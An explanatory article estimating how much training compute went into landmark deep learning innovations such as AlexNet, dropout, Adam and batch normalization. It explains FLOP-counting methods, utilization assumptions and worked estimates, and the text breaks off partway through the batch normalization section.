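# How much compute went into the landmark innovations of deep learning

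## How is the compute behind an innovation counted?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence behind current language models, image generators and speech recognition. It relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of the field's progress since 2012 comes from a few technical innovations. AlexNet, an image classifier, showed in 2012 how well a large network trained on graphics chips could perform. Dropout, Adam, batch normalization and residual connections followed between 2012 and 2015, and each made networks easier to train or more accurate on new examples. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design used in nearly all of today's language models.

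Compute is the calculating work that goes into AI systems. The largest models now take enormous amounts of it, but that doesn't tell us how much the innovations themselves took. If good ideas came out of small experiments, limits on computing hardware may do little to hold back new ones, and AI systems that carry out research might find many of them without giant data centers. Both conclusions look much weaker if the ideas needed the largest machines of their day. The answer depends a good deal on what one counts, so two people can do the arithmetic correctly and still get figures for the same paper that differ by a factor of five.

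### Why testing an idea uses compute

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, which go through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. The final layer's output is the network's answer, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 60 million parameters and 500,000 neurons, and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes.

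A network's parameters start out random, so its first answers are worthless, and training improves them step by step. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far the output is from the correct answer. It then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A training run is the whole process, from random parameters to a finished network. AlexNet's run lasted 90 epochs, meaning that it went through its full set of about 1.2 million photographs 90 times.

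Most of the multiplications in a layer do not depend on one another, so a machine can do them at the same time. That suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally built to draw video-game images by doing many small calculations at once.

Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a change to a network, such as a new kind of layer or a new rule for adjusting the parameters, will help. They have to train one network with the change and another without it, then compare them. Two runs are rarely enough, because the benefit may depend on the size of the network, the data, or settings such as how much each training step adjusts the parameters. A convincing paper therefore reports many runs, including ablations, which remove or change one component to see what it contributes. These runs account for most of the compute behind an innovation.

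### Counting operations and timing hardware

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication or addition. Analysts measure an experiment's total compute in FLOP. FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Many authors write "FLOPS" for both the total and the speed. A petaflop/s-day is a total, the number of operations performed in one day at a quadrillion per second, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

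Few of the older papers state their total compute, so later analysts have had to estimate it. OpenAI did this for a range of well-known results in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, using two methods that are still standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, covers both in more detail in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

One method is to count the operations:

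training compute ≈ operations in one forward pass × 3 × examples × epochs

The 3 accounts for the forward pass plus the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue into the layer before. Each of these calculations takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass.

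For language models, a short formula can replace the full count of operations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation. The formula does not work for image networks like AlexNet, which apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so their operations have to be counted layer by layer.

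The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × running time × utilization

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that a program achieves, and it is always below 1. Memory often cannot supply data as fast as the chip can process it, chips that work together must exchange results over slower links, and some steps cannot start until others finish.

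AlexNet makes a convenient worked example, since its makers reported that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. OpenAI took the midpoint of 5.5 days (475,200 seconds), a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s per card and a utilization of 0.33:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 475,200 s × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI also counted AlexNet's operations directly and got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The two estimates agree so closely partly by luck, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. For a much larger project, an automated search for network designs, its two methods gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI compared both methods on several models and found gaps of up to 1.7 times, while Erben and colleagues found a typical gap of 1.4 times across 23 pairs of estimates. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers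 who must estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act, accepts either method and allows a 30% margin of error. Those developers have their own logs, whereas someone working from a decade-old paper usually has only a sentence or two about the hardware.

### Where the errors come in

AlexNet's running time adds little uncertainty, since assuming five days instead of six changes the total by less than a fifth. Utilization matters far more because nobody reported it. The table keeps the GPUs and the 5.5-day running time fixed and changes only the assumed utilization.

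| Assumed utilization | Basis for the assumption | Total FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Rough guess for code that nobody has optimized hard, in a forecast that Epoch AI cites | 1.5 × 10^17 | 0.0017 |
| 0.30 | Low end of Epoch AI's single-GPU tests on image networks | 4.5 × 10^17 | 0.0052 |
| 0.33 | OpenAI's usual assumption for GPUs | 5.0 × 10^17 | 0.0058 |
| 0.75 | High end of the same single-GPU tests | 1.1 × 10^18 | 0.013 |
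| 1.00 | Theoretical ceiling | 1.5 × 10^18 | 0.017 |

An operation count can be used to check the estimate. Dividing OpenAI's count by the ceiling in the last row implies that AlexNet's code ran at a little over 30% of peak, so 0.33 was a good guess. When a paper gives too little detail to count operations, the estimate can't be checked this way, and the true figure could easily be double or half the estimate.

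Another source of error is the definition of an operation. Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the product to a running sum. Many chips carry out this pair of operations as one instruction, and some measuring software counts it as one FLOP. Chip makers count it as two when they state peak speeds, and Epoch AI and OpenAI do the same. OpenAI's appendix gives AlexNet's forward pass as "0.75 GFLOPS", but those 0.75 billion operations are multiply-adds, and a separate factor of two later in the calculation converts them into FLOP. Anyone who copied the figure and missed the factor would get half the right total. Doubling a number that was already in FLOP would give twice the right total. If one paper's figure were halved and another's doubled, a comparison between them would be off by a factor of four.

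Number formats can cause similar trouble. A data sheet lists several peak speeds for the same chip, because halving the number of bits used to store each number typically doubles the peak. Epoch AI advises assuming the 32-bit figure for work from before 2019, which includes all six landmark innovations.

### Four budgets behind one paper

All of this concerns a single training run, but an innovation usually takes many. The headline run is the one that produced a paper's main result. AlexNet's figure of 5 × 10^17 FLOP covers only that run, as do most commonly cited figures, because papers tend to describe the headline run most fully.

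A larger count covers every run reported in the paper, including comparisons and ablations. Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up these runs, where possible from the papers, for 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The total for the transformer was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times OpenAI's figure for the same paper, which is 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Most of the difference comes from the choice of what to include.

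Full project compute also covers tuning, failed runs and abandoned designs. Authors seldom publish it. In its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asks authors for the compute of each run, an estimate of the total, and whether the whole project needed more than the paper reports, but not how much more. The difference can be large. In the project behind the speech model Moshi, training the final models took less than 4% of the compute, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

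Barnett points out that the total compute of the reported experiments is a lower bound on what the researchers used, but not on what the innovation required, because another team might have reached the same result with fewer or smaller runs. Historical compute use alone therefore doesn't establish how much was necessary.

The last budget is the compute used for later validation at larger scale. Many ideas first appear in small experiments, and other groups then test them on bigger networks, often over several papers and years. Estimates of the compute behind an idea normally leave this later work out. That seems right for judging who could have invented the idea, but wrong for judging how much compute the field used to find out that the idea could be trusted.

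Published conventions tend toward the narrow end of this range. Epoch AI recommends leaving out the runs in which researchers tweak a design, and Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded experimental branches. The European Commission likewise lets developers exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into better training techniques. These exclusions make sense for measuring a finished model, but they suit an innovation badly because the lessons are what the research was meant to produce. Databases of training compute are therefore a poor source for the total compute behind a discovery, although they are a good source for headline runs.

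### Total operations and hardware capacity

A total in FLOP doesn't show how many chips a researcher needed at once, so Barnett records hardware capacity separately. This is the combined peak FLOP/s of the machines an experiment ran on, regardless of how long they ran. It is about 3.2 TFLOP/s for AlexNet's two cards and 85 TFLOP/s for the transformer's eight GPUs.

An innovation can need large hardware capacity but very few operations. ZeRO, a 2019 method for spreading the memory needed for training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations by Barnett's estimate, but ran on hardware with a capacity of 50,000 TFLOP/s. At AlexNet's utilization, hardware of that capacity would finish AlexNet's headline run in about half a minute. ZeRO changes how the chips share the work but not the mathematics, so its inventors didn't need to train a network to the end to check that the answers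 were still good. A few forward and backward passes would show whether the method saved memory, but a method for coordinating hundreds of chips is hard to test without hundreds of chips. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog used negligible FLOP, and most of those nine ran on thousands of TFLOP/s or more.

It is easier to make up for a lack of chips with time. A researcher with few chips can often run them for longer if the network fits into their memory. A large total in FLOP may therefore reflect a long running time rather than access to a lot of equipment, which a large hardware capacity does show.

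### Cheap compared with what?

Whether 5 × 10^17 FLOP is a small number depends on the measure. The simplest is the absolute amount, in operations or in money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by multiplying the hours a chip would need by its hourly rent. With their assumptions for a recent Nvidia chip (15 to 35% utilization, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), AlexNet's headline run would cost between 60 cents and three dollars. A network that small would probably use the chip less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the run would cost less than $30. Nearly everything from the 2010s is small by this measure, so it is a poor guide to what the work demanded at the time.

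An innovation's compute can also be compared with that of a frontier run, one of the largest training runs in the world at the time. OpenAI found that the compute in the largest runs grew roughly tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, so a budget at the frontier one year could be a tenth of the frontier the next. The transformer's headline run, five years after AlexNet, used about 15 times as much compute, yet OpenAI listed the transformer among results that needed only modest amounts and AlexNet among those that used a lot for their time. A frontier run should be compared with a single run from a paper, because counting all the paper's experiments would make the transformer look five times closer to the frontier than it was.

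Whether an idea had to wait for hardware depends partly on how much compute earlier researchers could have used. In OpenAI's historical data, training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, or 32-fold in a decade. If that trend is a fair guide to the hardware available to researchers, a comparable team in 2002 would have needed about six months for AlexNet's five-and-a-half-day training run, not counting tuning or failed runs.

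## What did AlexNet and dropout cost?

AlexNet's main training run took less than a week on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards. The whole project took about a year and built on GPU programs that several groups had been writing since the mid-2000s. Dropout came out of the same University of Toronto laboratory in the same year. Its inventors first tried it on small images of handwritten digits. Their run on ImageNet, the photograph collection that AlexNet also used, took four days on one card.

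### What AlexNet combined

AlexNet is a convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image, so a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to them everywhere. AlexNet has five of these layers, the first with 96 filters that each cover 11 × 11 pixels. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. These three layers hold nearly all of the 60 million parameters.

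According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet differed little in structure from the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting, but LeCun's 1998 network had only 60,000 parameters. AlexNet's newer parts made it possible to train a network a thousand times larger in a reasonable time, without it memorizing its training images.

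One of those parts was the rectified linear unit. A neuron's sum passes through a fixed function before it goes on to the next layer. This function was usually tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out as it approaches −1 or 1. Where the curve is flat, changing the weights hardly affects the output, so the backward pass produces only tiny corrections and learning slows down. A rectified unit outputs max(0, x), which is the sum itself if positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is the same for every positive input, however large.

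Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compared the two functions on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately for each function, and a four-layer network with rectified units reached 25% error on its training images six times faster than the same network with tanh units. If that factor had held for AlexNet, the tanh version would have needed about a month on the same two cards. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* credits the rectified unit, which came from earlier work by Nair and Hinton, with making experiments on such large networks possible.

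ImageNet contains over 15 million labeled photographs, and an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories. The contest's main score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 the Toronto team scored 15.3%. The runner-up scored 26.2% by combining classifiers that used hand-designed features, such as measurements of the edges in each image patch. On the 2010 contest's images, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method.

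The winning entry reached 15.3% error by averaging the predictions of seven networks. The headline run trained a single AlexNet, which scored 18.2%, and averaging five brought that down to 16.4%. The other two networks were first trained on all 15 million photographs. The paper doesn't give the number of passes through that larger set, but each pass takes about 12 times as many operations as a pass through the contest's 1.2 million images, so about seven passes would have matched AlexNet's whole 90-epoch run. The winning entry therefore took at least five times the compute of the headline run, and probably more than seven times.

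### Why two cards?

Each GTX 580 card had 3 GB of memory. During training, a card has to store the weights, a running record of recent adjustments to each weight, and the output of every neuron for the 128 images in the current batch, because the backward pass needs those outputs. The team found that 1.2 million images were enough to train networks too big for one card.

So they put half of each layer's neurons on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Each half of the third convolutional layer, for example, takes input from both cards, while each half of the fourth takes input only from its own card. They could adjust the pattern of connections until exchanging results took an acceptable share of the time.

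The two-card network had a top-1 error (the share of wrong first guesses) 1.7 percentage points lower than a one-card version with about half as many filters in its convolutional layers. Its top-5 error was 1.2 points lower, and it trained slightly faster. The second card brought a fairly small improvement, and a one-card AlexNet would still have beaten the best earlier result on the 2010 images by more than six points.

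The AlexNet team wrote that the main limits on the network's size were GPU memory and how long they were willing to train it, and that faster GPUs and bigger data sets would improve the results without any new ideas.

### How dropout works

A network with 60 million parameters can learn accidental details of 1.2 million training images that are of no use on new ones. This is overfitting, and dropout reduces it. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced the method, and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, gave the full account. It works like this:

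1. For each training example, the program picks neurons at random to leave out. It usually omits each neuron in the hidden layers (those between input and output) with probability 0.5, and each input with probability 0.2.
2. The forward and backward passes run through the thinned network that remains. The omitted neurons output zero and get no correction from that example.
3. For the next example, the program makes a fresh random choice.
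4. After training, the program uses all the neurons but multiplies each neuron's outgoing weights by the probability that it was present.

The last step, halving the weights, keeps signals at their average level from training. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 and its outgoing weight is 0.6. In training it contributes 1.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.6. With the weight halved to 0.3, it contributes 0.6 every time.

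The main argument for dropout is that it approximates the average of many networks without training each one separately. Separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes, so their average prediction is usually better than any single network's, as AlexNet's contest scores illustrate. But training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one. If dropout can omit any of n neurons, the network has 2^n thinned versions, and dropout trains a random sample of them. They all share one set of weights, so what one version learns carries over to the others. A single pass through the full network, with its weights scaled down, then approximates the average of all the versions.

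Hinton and colleagues state that the full network's prediction exactly equals the geometric mean of the predictions of all the thinned networks if the network has one hidden layer and a standard output layer that gives probabilities. In deeper networks the two are only approximately equal. Srivastava and colleagues tested this approximation by sampling thinned networks and averaging their predictions directly. They needed about 50 samples per test image to match a single pass through the full network, and further samples helped very little.

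Dropout also stops neurons from depending on specific other neurons. In ordinary training, one neuron can learn to correct another's mistakes in a way that may work only on the training images. Because dropout keeps removing neurons during training, each one has to be useful in many different combinations. In networks trained on digits, Srivastava and colleagues found that individual neurons detected recognizable strokes and edges with dropout, but mostly unrecognizable patterns without it.

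### What the dropout experiments found, and on what hardware

The table gives error rates without and with dropout from the two papers.

| Data set | Task | 2012 paper | 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.6% → 1.1% | 1.60% → 1.35% |
| Street View House Numbers | Digits in photographs | not tested | 3.95% → 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny photographs, 10 classes | 16.6% → 15.6% | 14.98% → 12.61% |
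| CIFAR-100 | Tiny photographs, 100 classes | not tested | 43.48% → 37.20% |
| ImageNet (2010 contest) | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 48.6% → 42.4% | 37.5% with dropout (AlexNet) |
| TIMIT | Speech sounds | 22.7% → 19.7% | 23.4% → 21.8% |
| Reuters | Topics of news articles | 31.05% → 29.62% | 31.05% → 29.62% |

On a small genetics data set in the 2014 paper, dropout raised a quality score from 440 to 567. A Bayesian neural network, which weights each possible network by how well it explains the data, scored 623 but is much slower.

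Not all of these comparisons isolate the effect of dropout. The MNIST baseline is another group's result, the best published for an ordinary network. According to the 2012 paper's appendix, the ImageNet network without dropout lacked two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly when dropout was off. Part of the six-point gain therefore came from using a bigger network, though that network was usable only with dropout. Hinton and colleagues also chose their speech and image networks by testing "a large number of different architectures" and keeping the one that did best with dropout, which tilts the comparison in dropout's favor.

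The cleanest evidence for dropout comes from MNIST. Srivastava and colleagues trained six network designs with and without dropout, without retuning the settings for each design, and dropout lowered the error in every case. In another test, they kept one design and changed only the method of preventing overfitting. The error was 1.62% with a standard penalty on large weights and 1.05% with dropout and a cap on weight size.

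For the image networks, Hinton and colleagues used a single GTX 580. CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes, and ImageNet took four days with dropout and two without. OpenAI based its estimate on the four-day run:

1 × 1.54 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 345,600 s × 0.33 ≈ 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0021 petaflop/s-days

That is a little over a third of AlexNet's main training run. The 2014 paper names the GPU software used but gives no running times.

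Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the MNIST runs, but the 2012 paper gives enough detail to make one. A fully connected network uses each weight only once per image, so the short formula for language models works here too, with images in place of tokens. The smallest network in the paper had two hidden layers of 800 neurons, or about 1.28 million weights, and trained for 3,000 epochs on 60,000 images:

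6 × 1.28 × 10^6 × 60,000 × 3,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP

The largest network, with two layers of 2,000 units, comes to 6 × 10^15 FLOP. At a third of its peak speed, a GTX 580 would need about 45 minutes to train the first network and a little over three hours to train the largest. Hinton and colleagues plotted results for four designs, each with and without dropout on the inputs. The eight runs total about 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP, or 6% of AlexNet's headline run. Even the largest MNIST network of 2014, which had more parameters than AlexNet, would have taken less than a tenth of AlexNet's compute if it used the same batch size as in 2012.

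Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout makes the same network take two to three times as long to train, because every example trains a different thinned version of it and the corrections partly cancel out. AlexNet needed roughly twice as many training steps with dropout as without. Dropout uses this extra compute to get more out of a limited set of examples, which was worthwhile in 2012, when labeled images were scarce and a few more days on a gaming card cost little.

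### The work that came before

AlexNet was not the first neural network to run on a GPU. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) dates the practice to 2004. AlexNet's closest forerunner appeared in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), by Cireşan, Meier, Schmidhuber and colleagues, about a year and a half before the ImageNet contest. Their convolutional networks ran 10 to 60 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. For one large network, a pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. The networks set records on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NORB, a set of stereo images of toys and other objects.

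Cireşan and colleagues had more hardware than the AlexNet team: a machine with four cards, two of them GTX 580s. For NORB, one of their small data sets, they trained 250 networks in four configurations, repeating each configuration 50 or 100 times with different random starting weights. At the five epochs they say a network needed, their running times add up to about 25 days on one card. AlexNet's headline run took less than half as much compute, 11 card-days, for a single run on a large data set.

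Krizhevsky had also been writing GPU code since at least 2010. His web page has convolution routines from that year for an older card, the GTX 280, and a one-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that ran about 140 times faster than a CPU version, though he suspected that better CPU code would narrow the gap. His later package for the GTX 580, cuda-convnet, was several times faster still, and both AlexNet and the dropout experiments on images used it.

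In 2025 the Computer History Museum published AlexNet's source code with its curator's account of the project, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). According to that account, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky in 2011 to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended cuda-convnet to work on several GPUs and trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. He spent the next year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it, until it beat its competitors.

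Hsu gives no count of those runs, but two cards running without a break for a year could have finished at most about 66 runs of AlexNet's length, or 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The true figure for that machine must be lower, since Krizhevsky presumably stopped some runs early and sometimes left the cards idle. Any experiments on the university's computers would add to that total.

Published top-1 error on the 2010 ImageNet images fell by nearly five points within months, which suggests a good deal of retraining. In July 2012 the dropout paper reported 42.4%, using a single-GPU network it called "very complicated". The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* on the conference's website gives 39.7% and 500,000 neurons. The paper itself gives 37.5% and 650,000 neurons, so the abstract probably describes an earlier, smaller version.

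The paper also reports more ImageNet runs than the headline figure covers. It gives results for the one-card network and for versions without three smaller features, and says that removing any of the five convolutional layers made the network worse. With the seven contest networks and one more for a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, that makes about 18 runs including the headline run, if each comparison took a full run. Together they would take at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP, and more once the larger data sets are counted properly. Eighteen runs of normal length would have taken the bedroom computer a little over three months. At 90 epochs, each network trained on 15 million photographs would have taken more than two months by itself, so those networks must have had fewer epochs or help from other machines.

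### Which results needed ImageNet?

Small experiments were enough to discover most of AlexNet's components. The comparison between rectified and tanh units used CIFAR-10. One of the smaller features, rescaling each neuron's output according to the activity of its neighbors, cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 13% to 11% and then lowered AlexNet's top-1 error by 1.4 points. Dropout had already shown a clear benefit on MNIST, in runs that took a few hours at most.

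Nobody could have predicted from a small test on MNIST alone how much dropout would help on other datasets, such as the gain of several points on ImageNet. Srivastava and colleagues trained one network on random subsets of MNIST and found no benefit with 100 or 500 images. The benefit grew as they added images, then shrank. With very little data, the network memorized everything despite dropout, and with plenty of data, there was less overfitting to prevent. They also attributed the small gain on Reuters, which had 200,000 training articles, to there being less overfitting.

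Convincing vision researchers that learned features beat hand-designed ones took a large data set. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most vision researchers at the time thought a vision system had to be designed by hand, and that a leading conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators for using neural networks. Success on small images did little to change this view. Cireşan's networks won four image recognition contests in 2011, including a traffic-sign contest in which they made fewer errors than people, but Hsu writes that these results could not persuade the field because the data sets were small. After AlexNet, almost all the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks.

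Showing that learned features could win on ImageNet may not have required all of AlexNet's compute. The dropout paper's network, trained for four days, had already beaten the best hand-designed system on the 2010 images, with an error rate of 42.4% against 45.7%, using about a third of AlexNet's operations. Its two-day network without dropout came within three points of that system. The first evidence therefore took less than 2 × 10^17 FLOP, plus the compute used for tuning. AlexNet widened the lead from three points to eight, then won a public contest by a margin that was hard to dismiss.

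### The same accuracy with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of newer image networks and counted the operations each needed to match an AlexNet they had trained themselves. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It trained for 22 times fewer epochs, and each epoch took half as many operations. At the same utilization, AlexNet's two cards would have completed this training in about three hours.

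The estimated efficiency gain depends on how Hernandez and Brown measured it. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and they calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. They also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for the newer networks than for AlexNet, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient. They counted only the compute used to train each finished network, not the compute used to find the better designs. They attribute the gain to several advances, including batch normalization and residual connections.

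## What did Adam, batch normalization and residual connections cost?

Adam, batch normalization and residual connections all appeared between December 2014 and December 2015, but they took very different amounts of compute. The largest single run behind Adam took about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly an eight-hundredth of AlexNet's main training run. The largest runs behind batch normalization and residual connections each took about 10^19 FLOP, about twenty times as much as AlexNet's. But both methods also showed a clear benefit in small experiments that one graphics card could finish within a day.

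### How Adam sets the size of each step

The backward pass calculates a number for each parameter, called its gradient. After each batch, the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. The learning rate is usually the same for the whole network, but gradients can be much larger in some layers than in others, so a rate that suits one layer may be far too high or too low for another.

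Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, replaced the raw gradient with two running averages for each parameter. If g is the parameter's gradient at step t, the program calculates:

m_t = β₁ × m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) × g

v_t = β₂ × v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) × g²

m̂ = m_t / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂ = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

new parameter = old parameter − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m estimates the average gradient (the first moment), v estimates the average squared gradient (the second moment), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam is short for "adaptive moment estimation". The recommended settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

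Both averages start at zero, so they are too close to zero at first, and the third line corrects this. If a parameter's first gradient is 4, m is 0.4 and v is 0.016. The correction restores them to 4 and 16, and the parameter moves by 0.001 × 4 / √16 = 0.001. A first gradient of 0.004 would also move it by 0.001, because the size of the gradient cancels out. Without the correction, the first step would be about three times as large, or ten times as large with β₂ = 0.9999. If later gradients keep changing sign, m averages out near zero while v stays large, so the steps shrink.

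Most of Adam's parts already existed. Adagrad, a 2011 method, divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. RMSProp, which Tieleman and Hinton presented in an online course in 2012, replaces the sum with a running average. Kingma and Ba added the bias correction and a running average of the gradient itself.

Adam uses very little compute of its own. It stores two extra numbers per parameter and does about 14 operations per parameter at each step. In a fully connected layer, the forward and backward passes for a batch of 128 examples take 768 operations per parameter, so Adam adds less than 2%.

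### Adam's test problems

Kingma and Ba gave a mathematical argument that Adam converges, but only for convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a bowl. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the evidence that Adam works there came from experiments.

| Data | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Logistic regression (one layer) | About as fast as SGD with momentum, faster than Adagrad |
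| IMDB movie reviews | Logistic regression on the 10,000 most common words | As fast as Adagrad, much faster than SGD with momentum |
| MNIST digits | Two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons | Faster than the other methods tested |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer | Slightly faster than SGD with momentum, much faster than Adagrad |
| Not named | Variational autoencoder | As good as RMSProp or better |

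Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress each example into a short code, here 50 numbers, and to rebuild the example from that code.

The largest single run was probably the CIFAR-10 network, which trained for 45 epochs. The layer sizes are known, but an operation count needs a few assumptions: images of 32 × 32 pixels, convolutions that keep an image's size, pooling steps that halve its width and height, and all 50,000 training images in each epoch. The convolutional layers then take 4.9, 26.2 and 13.1 million multiply-adds per image, and the fully connected layers about 2.1 million:

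46.3 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 50,000 × 45 ≈ 6 × 10^14 FLOP

If the convolutions trimmed the edges of the images, the true figure would be lower. The larger MNIST network would have needed nearly 1,000 epochs to use as much compute. One of AlexNet's GTX 580 cards, running at a third of its peak, would finish the CIFAR-10 run in about 20 minutes.

OpenAI puts Adam at less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^16 FLOP. That is about a hundred times the estimate for the CIFAR-10 run, but OpenAI meant it as an upper bound and chose cautious values wherever information was missing. Tuning could also explain the difference, if the bound includes it. Kingma and Ba searched a "dense grid" of settings for each method and reported only the best. If they tried 30 settings for each of three methods, the CIFAR-10 search would have taken 90 runs and about 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or 30 hours on the same card.

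The autoencoder test shows how a search can use more compute than the largest run. Kingma and Ba tried two values of β₁, three of β₂ and a range of step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.1, with and without bias correction. Even with five step sizes, that makes 60 runs. If each run went through MNIST 100 times, the search would total about 1.9 × 10^15 FLOP, three times as much as the CIFAR-10 run. It showed that with β₂ close to 1, training became unstable without bias correction.

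Kingma and Ba ran some of their experiments with Adam on the Dutch national research computing infrastructure, but they don't say how many processors they used or for how long. None of the listed tests would have required more than one GPU.

On CIFAR-10, the hardest problem, Adam was barely faster than well-tuned SGD. But much of Adam's appeal is that it adapts the step sizes by itself, whereas researchers using SGD often picked a smaller learning rate for the convolutional layers by hand. Adapting them automatically can save whole training runs, which a comparison of each method's best run leaves out. The tests were too small to show how well the advantage would hold in far larger networks, but Adam remained in wide use. More than ten years later, *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still presents it as a general-purpose method and suggests a variant, AdamW, for networks that have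 to do well on new examples.

### How batch normalization works

During training, the early layers of a network keep changing, so the numbers that reach the later layers keep changing too. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this internal covariate shift. They argued that it slows training because every layer has to keep adapting to a new range of inputs. Their remedy was to rescale each neuron's sum, using the other examples in the same batch as a reference. For a batch of n examples, in which a neuron's sums are x₁ to x_n, the layer calculates:

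μ = (x₁ + … + x_n) / n

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_n − μ)²) / n

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ × x̂ + β

If the sums for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean is 5 and their variance is also 5, so the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β (not Adam's β) during training like any other parameters, so it can stretch and shift the values, or even undo the normalization if that works best. After training, the program uses fixed averages for μ and σ², so the answer for one image doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

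With batch normalization, multiplying all of a neuron's weights by ten barely changes its output, because the standard deviation used to normalize it also grows tenfold. The gradient for those weights becomes ten times smaller, which keeps large weights from growing out of control. The network can therefore train at a much higher learning rate.

In batch normalization, the backward pass has to account for how the batch mean μ and variance σ² depend on the weights. In early trials, Ioffe and Szegedy calculated μ and σ² outside the gradient descent step, and the model blew up. They don't say how much compute those trials took.

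### From a toy network to ImageNet

Ioffe and Szegedy first tested the method on MNIST, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained the network with and without batch normalization for 50,000 steps, using 60 images per step. With about 99,400 weights, each run comes to:

6 × 99,400 × 60 × 50,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP

That is less than 1/250,000 of the compute used in AlexNet's headline run. A GTX 580 running at a third of its peak speed would need about 3.5 seconds, though in practice such a small network would run far less efficiently. The network with batch normalization learned faster and reached higher accuracy on new digits. The inputs to a typical neuron in its last hidden layer also stayed much steadier during training.

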